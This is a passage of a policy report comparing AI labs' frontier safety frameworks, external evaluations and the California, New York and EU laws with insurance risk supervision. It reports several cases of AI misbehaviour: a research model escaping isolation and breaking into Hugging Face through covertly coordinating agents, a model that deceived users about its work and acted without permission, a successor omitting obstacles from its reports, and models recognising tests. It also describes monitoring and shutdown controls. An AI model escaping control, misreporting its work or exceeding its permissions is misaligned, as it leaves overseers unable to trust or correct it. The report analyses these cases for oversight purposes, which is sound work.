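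Anthropic's treatment of reviewers has changed more. In a year, METR went from commenting on drafts to working inside the company with access to training data and forecasts. The reviews may have made Anthropic more comfortable with scrutiny, but the company also gives other reasons. Its chief executive had publicly committed the company to stronger outside assessment in September, and it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

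Anthropic is extending the arrangement to other organisations, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture has more staff and money than METR, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may find it harder to publish a finding that discourages them from adopting it.

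Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's timetable. The company could have outside reviewers read it before the executives approve it, when their comments can still change the decision as well as the wording.

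## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs: frameworks and release decisions

OpenAI offers clearer cases than Anthropic of safety concerns changing a decision. In 2026, it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra and then abandoned the release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But a lab can act on a safety concern independently of its framework, so we have to ask which rule OpenAI applied in each decision.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

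Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff report on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards the model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation. A safety committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

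Safeguards for a model at the "High" or "Critical" threshold must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain, so the company's employees must judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI may relax a requirement if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the release has happened, announce the change publicly and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

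The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early warning tests. If a model reaches an alert threshold in one of them, the company works out how close the model is to a "critical capability level" and prepares a response. Before the general release of a model that has reached such a level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body has to find it adequate. Google DeepMind also warned in the framework that it might not adopt the measures if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This exception is looser than OpenAI's because it has no list of conditions.

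Insurers have no such exception. An insurer whose competitors hold too little capital must still meet its own SCR.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it complies with new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In the new document, OpenAI commits to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It will also record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. These conditions resemble the triggers that EIOPA wants insurers to define for a new ORSA, and the record would help a later reader check the original judgement. The framework makes input from outside experts optional.

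### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to isolate it during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a different model, the upcoming GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires. This may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

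In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also estimated that monitoring a model's work used about 20% as much computing power as the work itself. OpenAI would not have accepted these delays and the extra computing if it had only wanted a good document.

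On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, about three and a half weeks after it had begun to act. When tests are uncertain, a threshold should prompt action before the lab is sure. The framework explains only part of OpenAI's early response, however. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra, and a company whose model had just broken into another firm's systems would probably have tightened its controls anyway.

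OpenAI released Astra in early September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence behind the decision. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the July break-in, the models faced very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

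A result of zero is encouraging, but how strong this evidence is depends on the number of tests. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent tests without misbehaving. The model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions and limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, so it did not rely on these scores alone. But OpenAI itself judged whether the test results and safeguards were sufficient.

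### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

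These two faults make each other worse. When an assistant exceeds its instructions, the user can correct it if it reports what it did, but a false report may mean the user never finds out.

OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) takes the quoted phrase in its title from OpenAI's confirmation that it had shelved the model. The article doesn't identify the bar, and OpenAI's published framework only partly explains what it was.

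The Preparedness Framework sorts models by their dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour. A model's capability does not determine whether it is honest, so a capability threshold alone would not have caught the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the tests for deception and for obeying restrictions in a chapter on alignment, separate from the one on preparedness.

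The framework may still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI had said in September that a model at the Critical cyber threshold might cause harm on its own, so it held such models to a very high standard of alignment. Under that standard, poor behaviour counts as a missing safeguard. GPT-6.1 Astra probably met the threshold, since OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. But Jain attributed the decision to the alignment results, and OpenAI had already written in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

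Most likely, an internal alignment standard that OpenAI had tightened over the summer stopped the release. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a risk that its own thresholds did not measure, since the most common fault in weak ORSAs is that the insurer considers only the risks in the official formula. However, outsiders can't tell how strict an unpublished standard is or whether the lab later lowers it.

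OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. OpenAI gave up a launch but kept its place in the market, and it had a successor ready about seven weeks later.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that a private firm should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. An insurer in a similar position would have a supervisor who could overrule it. If OpenAI had decided to release the model, its framework would have given no outsider the power to stop it.

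### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and published *Managing frontier AI risk* the next day. In it, the company describes the process its most capable models now go through and acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the process in detail.

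A model starts in research, where OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. It then moves to internal use, where it can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code, and finally to public release. A safety review of the model and its safeguards precedes each move, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. Before internal use, for example, staff test whether the model evades restrictions and replay records of real coding work to see how it would behave.

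The review before internal use is an important addition because a model with access to a lab's own systems can do harm long before any customer sees it. OpenAI had learned this from incidents that led it to pause internal use of a new model in July. It explained that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public release at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good scores less reassuring.

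Failing to mention an obstacle is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not always tell users what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions may have been rarer or less serious, and it may have asked for permission more reliably. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to check this. OpenAI publishes such scores in a system card when it releases a model, so it would not normally publish them for a model it shelved.

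It would also help to know whether the standard is fixed or changes with each model. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, which suggests a rule that a new model must be about as well behaved as the last. Such a rule can let standards slip. Suppose a model misreports 2% of its tasks, and OpenAI accepts each successor as "similar" if its rate is no more than a tenth higher than the previous model's. After five releases the rate could reach 3.2%. A fixed ceiling of 2.5% would have stopped the third successor. Mowshowitz adds that the same score may become less acceptable over time, because more capable models do harder work.

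The table lists OpenAI's main decisions of these months and the most likely basis for each.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|
| July: pause internal use of a new model | Incidents that earlier tests had missed | Internal judgement |
| August: slow work on GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber ability not ruled out | Published framework |
| Summer: pause some training for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in and evidence about Astra | Both |
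| September: release GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards judged sufficient | Published framework |
| September: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding instructions | Internal alignment standard |
| November: release GPT-6.2 Astra | Passed OpenAI's safety review | Both |

### A check on OpenAI's own promises

Under a rule OpenAI set itself in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious monitoring alerts about it was false. An incident tested the company's ability to respond in practice on 20 September, when a research model reached the internet through a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

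According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff missed the 30-minute target by a wide margin. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two more barriers.

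OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system now also stops the work automatically when it detects a connection to the internet. The automatic stop is the more useful change, because most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order.

Few Irish insurers performed this kind of back-test. OpenAI published both a prediction about its own conduct and an account of an event that tested it, so readers can compare the two. The comparison covers one incident, so it can't show how OpenAI usually performs.

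On 28 September OpenAI also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A dated document would show what a lab believed before it saw the results. In November the company brought in the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models and safeguards from within. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

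### Is AI speeding up Google DeepMind's work?

Google DeepMind has made two statements about its progress that seem to conflict. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

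Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster. Suppose a lab's index used to rise by 10 points a year from human work alone. If human work now adds only 6 points because the easy improvements are gone, and AI adds the other 4, AI is a major factor but the index still rises by 10. More frequent releases don't show that progress has sped up, since a lab can gain the same 10 points in two large steps or four small ones.

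The causes that the company and Kavukcuoglu gave are harder to reconcile. In October Google DeepMind attributed its best recent result to computing power and investment, but seven weeks later Kavukcuoglu gave much of the credit to AI. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind, or may have been speaking loosely in an interview. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on measurements, but it doesn't cover later gains.

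The question affects the framework because one of Google DeepMind's 2025 capability levels concerns AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The company's models had not reached that level, according to the October figures. If the November remark reflects a real change, the company should be able to show it with an updated figure from the same index, which would be better evidence than either statement.

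### Scores for the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Each score is a percentage of full marks.

The twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best of them on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from practices that no lab had adopted. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, set a capability threshold at which they would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks. Insurers' reports often lacked a systematic search for unknown risks too, but the SCR gives insurers a number to start from.

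These scores have an advantage over most insurance reviews because Stelling and colleagues name the companies and make recommendations to each. But the scores cover only what companies have written down. OpenAI would get little credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra if the standard behind that decision appears in no framework, and a company could get credit for a rule it never applies. An average score also hides which gaps matter. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a company with no rule for pausing would lose only about 1.5 points for it.

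Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to how these companies compare now.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed them for its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). One company said outsiders had completed all their tests of cyberattack skills, scheming and awareness of being tested before it gave its staff broad access to the model. Another said its outside tests finished only after it had given staff that access. The second company's tests might have been equally good, but they came too late to affect internal use. Like the Isle of Man questionnaire, the survey relies on companies' own answers, though a company gains nothing by admitting that its tests came late.

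### METR's review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest counterpart to an insurance supervisor's thematic review. It covers one subject, the risk from AI agents that labs use internally, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR reviewed the companies rather than their product launches, so a lab could not avoid review by keeping its best model private.

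Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write before they answer. Each also supplied unpublished information about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The Central Bank of Ireland similarly writes to individual insurers and gives feedback to the industry.

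METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months as models improved.

The companies could not veto the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections. But the companies could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR promised to mention this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It reported that the companies had removed nothing important, apart from the cases it noted.

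The most serious weakness is that any company could have left the review without the public learning of it, until it approved the use of its information. If five companies had started and the one with the worst results had left, the report would still have covered four, and its readers would have had no reason to suspect that the sample was biased. An Irish insurer, by contrast, can't withdraw from a thematic review over findings it dislikes.

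METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected what it wrote. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Insurance supervisors also publish general findings without naming firms, but they keep the names on file and can act on the findings, whereas METR can only hope that a company will respond to its private report.

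The pilot still went further than the scoring studies could, because METR examined the models themselves and the companies' internal practices. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It could easily fix the worst flaw by announcing at the start which companies had agreed to take part, so that any later withdrawal would be public.

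## Laws in California, New York and the European Union that require frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require large AI developers to document how they manage catastrophic risk. Labs can't opt out of these laws, whereas a lab could leave METR's review without the public learning of it. California's requirements took effect in January 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's in August 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The two American laws require labs to publish their plans and follow them. Under the EU's law, officials can also decide whether a lab's risk management is good enough.

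### California's SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53, but the governor vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Another firm, Steptoe, notes that initial proposals would have required outside audits and, for certain AI, a "kill switch". SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires neither.

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

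Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the law. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
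- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from models it uses internally. It must review the framework at least once a year. With each new frontier model it releases, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved.

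Developers send two kinds of document only to the state's Office of Emergency Services: a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The law also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to comply, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives labs a reason to promise less. For example, a promise to consider outside input where appropriate is much harder to break than a promise to wait for two outside reviewers before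 a release.

A lab can also weaken a promise after making it. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version and publish the change a few weeks later.

California's law does not require anyone to judge the quality of a framework. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it does not have to review the frameworks or the quarterly summaries. The attorney general can sue over a document that is not "compliant", but a framework could address all ten required subjects and still be weak on each of them.

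Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses. But the law's section on penalties applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident faces no fine under it.

### New York's RAISE Act

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She and the legislature agreed to bring the act closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

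New York adopted California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk. The two states' requirements for frameworks differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. California requires a lab to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general would therefore have a somewhat better case than California's against a lab whose framework covers every subject vaguely.

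The larger difference is in who oversees the labs. New York has put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers and receives their ORSA reports. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the department now has authority over large AI developers with no connection to finance. The department also deals with the firms that new models may expose to attack. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that in September 2026 a New York regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful AI model can be a reason to update their risk assessments.

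The act creates a separate office, known as DIGIT, so the people who examine insurers won't necessarily examine labs. DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, previously ran compliance at an AI security company, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). But Gilman has colleagues in the same department who have read risk assessments for years, and officials in California's Office of Emergency Services are unlikely to have such colleagues.

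New York is also stricter than California in several practical ways:

- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so.
- A large developer that wants to send its summaries less often than quarterly needs the office's agreement. In California, it only has to choose a reasonable schedule and tell the state.
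- Large developers must register every two years and share the office's costs.
- The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The registration form is of limited use because it collects a developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no information about safety. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, about what a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in every minute.

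Like California, New York does not require anyone to judge a framework's quality. But New York's office can write rules to carry out the act, and it may also consider requiring further reports or requiring labs to send it their frameworks. SB 53 lets California's office make rules only about accepting federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

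The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

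Article 55 of the act requires the provider to evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't mention a framework. The requirement for one comes from the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. A provider can sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means.

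A signatory to this chapter must write a framework, assess at least once a year whether it needs updating, and give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted text. It has to consider four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), look for others, and decide beforehand what level of risk it would accept. For each model, it writes a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, and normally sends the report to the AI Office before release. The code also calls for evaluation by independent outsiders, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that can't find qualified evaluators.

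The public may see less under the code than in California, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the highest penalty New York's attorney general can seek for one violation.

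The table compares the three regimes with the ORSA as European insurers know it.

| Regime | Who must comply | Main documents | Published | Only to the authority | Updated | Who judges quality | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Framework; report on each new frontier model | Both, with redactions | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | Framework yearly; summaries quarterly | Nobody has to | Up to $1 million per violation |
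| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration | Both, with redactions; list of registered developers | As in California | As in California; registration every two years | Nobody has to, but the office can add reporting rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Framework; report on each model | Summaries where necessary | Full framework, model reports and incident reports | Framework yearly; reports when their reasoning may no longer hold | AI Office can, and can test the model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |
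| EU insurers, ORSA | Insurers under Solvency II | ORSA policy, record and reports | Description of the process | Full report | Yearly, and after a significant change in risk | Supervisor | Order to correct; exceptionally, more capital |

### Models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The American laws therefore don't classify some of the world's most capable models as frontier models.

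Anthropic is still covered. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained or begun to train even one model above the threshold, and "most" suggests that some Claude models were above it. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names Anthropic among the companies that must register.

But nearly all the duties apply only to the developer's frontier models. When Anthropic releases a Claude model below the threshold, the law does not require the company to publish a report, include the model in its quarterly summaries or report an incident that involves only that model. California encourages developers to report such incidents but doesn't require it.

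California's protection for whistleblowers is an exception because it defines catastrophic risk using "foundation model", a broader term with no computing threshold. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a grave danger from any of the developer's general-purpose models. New York's act contains no whistleblower section.

The exact count of computing power can decide whether the law covers a model. Suppose a lab uses 70% of the threshold on a model's first training run and 20% on reinforcement learning. The total is 90%, so the law doesn't cover the model. If the lab later uses another 15% to improve it, the total reaches 105%, and the improved version needs a report. The states' definitions don't mention computing power used to generate training data with another model, so a lab could argue that it doesn't count, even if that data accounts for much of the new model's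 ability.

The gap will probably grow as methods improve. In an example in Anthropic's policy, training methods become three times as efficient in a year. A model that takes twice the threshold amount of computing power to train this year would take only two thirds of that threshold next year, so the law would no longer cover a new model with the same abilities. Labs also get more computing power each year, which pushes their largest models back above the threshold, but Kaplan's statement suggests that this didn't happen for most Claude models in 2026.

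The practical loss may be small so far, because Anthropic publishes system cards and risk reports anyway. But it could stop publishing reports on these models without breaking either state's law. If its framework also covers weaker models, the attorney general might try to enforce those promises too, but a court would have to decide whether the law allows that.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the law covers, because neither state requires a lab to publish how much computing power it used to train a model. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

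The EU's rules can cover more models because their compute threshold is lower and the European Commission can designate models below it. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold in California and New York but is at five times the EU's. American insurance commissioners have a power similar to the Commission's, since they can require an ORSA from an exempt insurer whose risks worry them. The California and New York AI laws don't let officials cover a model below the compute threshold.

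By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. A computing threshold is simple and easy for developers to predict, but hard for outsiders to verify. A threshold based on a model's abilities would track the danger more closely, but a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it.

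The legislature would do better to use computing power and revenue only to identify the company, and then apply the duties to all its foundation models. It could let a lab file a very short report for a model that is clearly weaker than one it has already assessed. This approach would still miss a developer that has never crossed the thresholds, so the state would also need the power to designate such a developer.

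### Would labs have to report an escape?

The definition of an incident is also narrow and may not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation. Most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet together and coordinated the attack.

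California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the break-in is not known to have caused any of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

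A lawyer for a lab could argue that agents that slip past a barrier haven't deceived anybody. The state could argue that agents that secretly coordinate an escape are using deception to evade their developer's monitoring. One of the most serious AI incidents of the year is therefore a borderline case. Either way, the lab would have no duty to report if the model had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

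Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, as 高 reports. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, so OpenAI may not have had to tell the EU what its research model had done.

### What the authorities have done so far

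The EU's AI Office has been the most active. It started small, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, it sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

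Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and the AI Office had described its enforcement work to an advisory forum. These steps suggest that the AI Office intends to use its powers. But they are questions and warnings, and the public and other labs cannot learn from them what officials thought of a framework. By contrast, the Central Bank of Ireland gave feedback on the trial ORSAs to the whole Irish insurance industry before Solvency II took effect.

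California's first official account of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing a yearly report with anonymised totals. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. There are so few frontier developers that even a total may reveal which company had an incident, so the office may have to leave out details that would help other labs learn from it. The law doesn't require either report to discuss the frameworks.

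New York's DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that James had chosen the unit's leader and was still hiring staff.

Hochul has also announced a state research centre that will test AI models itself instead of relying on what companies say about them (Shanklin, 2026, *New York will independently test AI models*). This could make up for part of what the act lacks, although the act doesn't require a lab to give the state access to a model. The centre can test what a lab sells to the public, but it would need the lab's permission to examine a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

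The federal government may still block state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge those that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation. California and New York have reduced the conflict between their laws by copying each other's definitions, though they still set different deadlines for reporting incidents. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

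### Is disclosure enough?

California and New York had good reasons to require only disclosure. Experts don't yet agree on what a good framework contains, so officials grading one would have to invent a standard. Labs would then write their frameworks to fit that standard, much as American insurers feared they would have to follow every example in the NAIC's manual. If the standard were poor, every lab could make the same mistake.

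Publication also lets many people look for faults. Stelling and colleagues, who had no official power, scored twelve companies' frameworks by name. If a regulator approved a framework, the public might trust that framework too much, and the lab could point to the approval after an accident. In California, the stricter bill failed and the disclosure law passed, so the realistic alternative to disclosure may have been no law.

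Disclosure is much less useful when readers can't see the evidence. California and New York both let a lab redact a document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The lab has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years, but it doesn't have to send the original to the state. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's November study of Anthropic. An official who could read the original could check conclusions that the public has to take on trust.

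Requiring a lab to follow its own framework doesn't help if the framework is weak. Suppose a lab sets its capability thresholds so high that none of its models will reach them for years. During those years, it could publish the framework, file every summary on time and tell no lies without having to add a safeguard. The attorney general would have nothing to sue over, and only someone with the authority to question the thresholds could object.

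Governments have some difficulty staffing such reviews because labs compete for the same experts and can pay them more, but the workload is small. If eight large developers registered in New York and each filed four summaries a year, the office would receive 32, compared with the roughly 300 ORSA reports that American insurance regulators receive. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would also let states share the work of reading them. The act already allows DIGIT to pass the summaries to other government bodies.

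The case for some review is stronger than the case against it, and a state could review frameworks without licensing every model. DIGIT could use its existing powers to collect labs' frameworks, compare them with the quarterly summaries, and ask about any inconsistencies. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report, which can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could use that report to give the whole industry feedback without naming a lab, as insurance supervisors do after a thematic review. To check the labs' conclusions, DIGIT would also need the unredacted evidence, and a lab might well go to court to challenge a rule that required it.

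## Applying the insurance findings to the labs' documents

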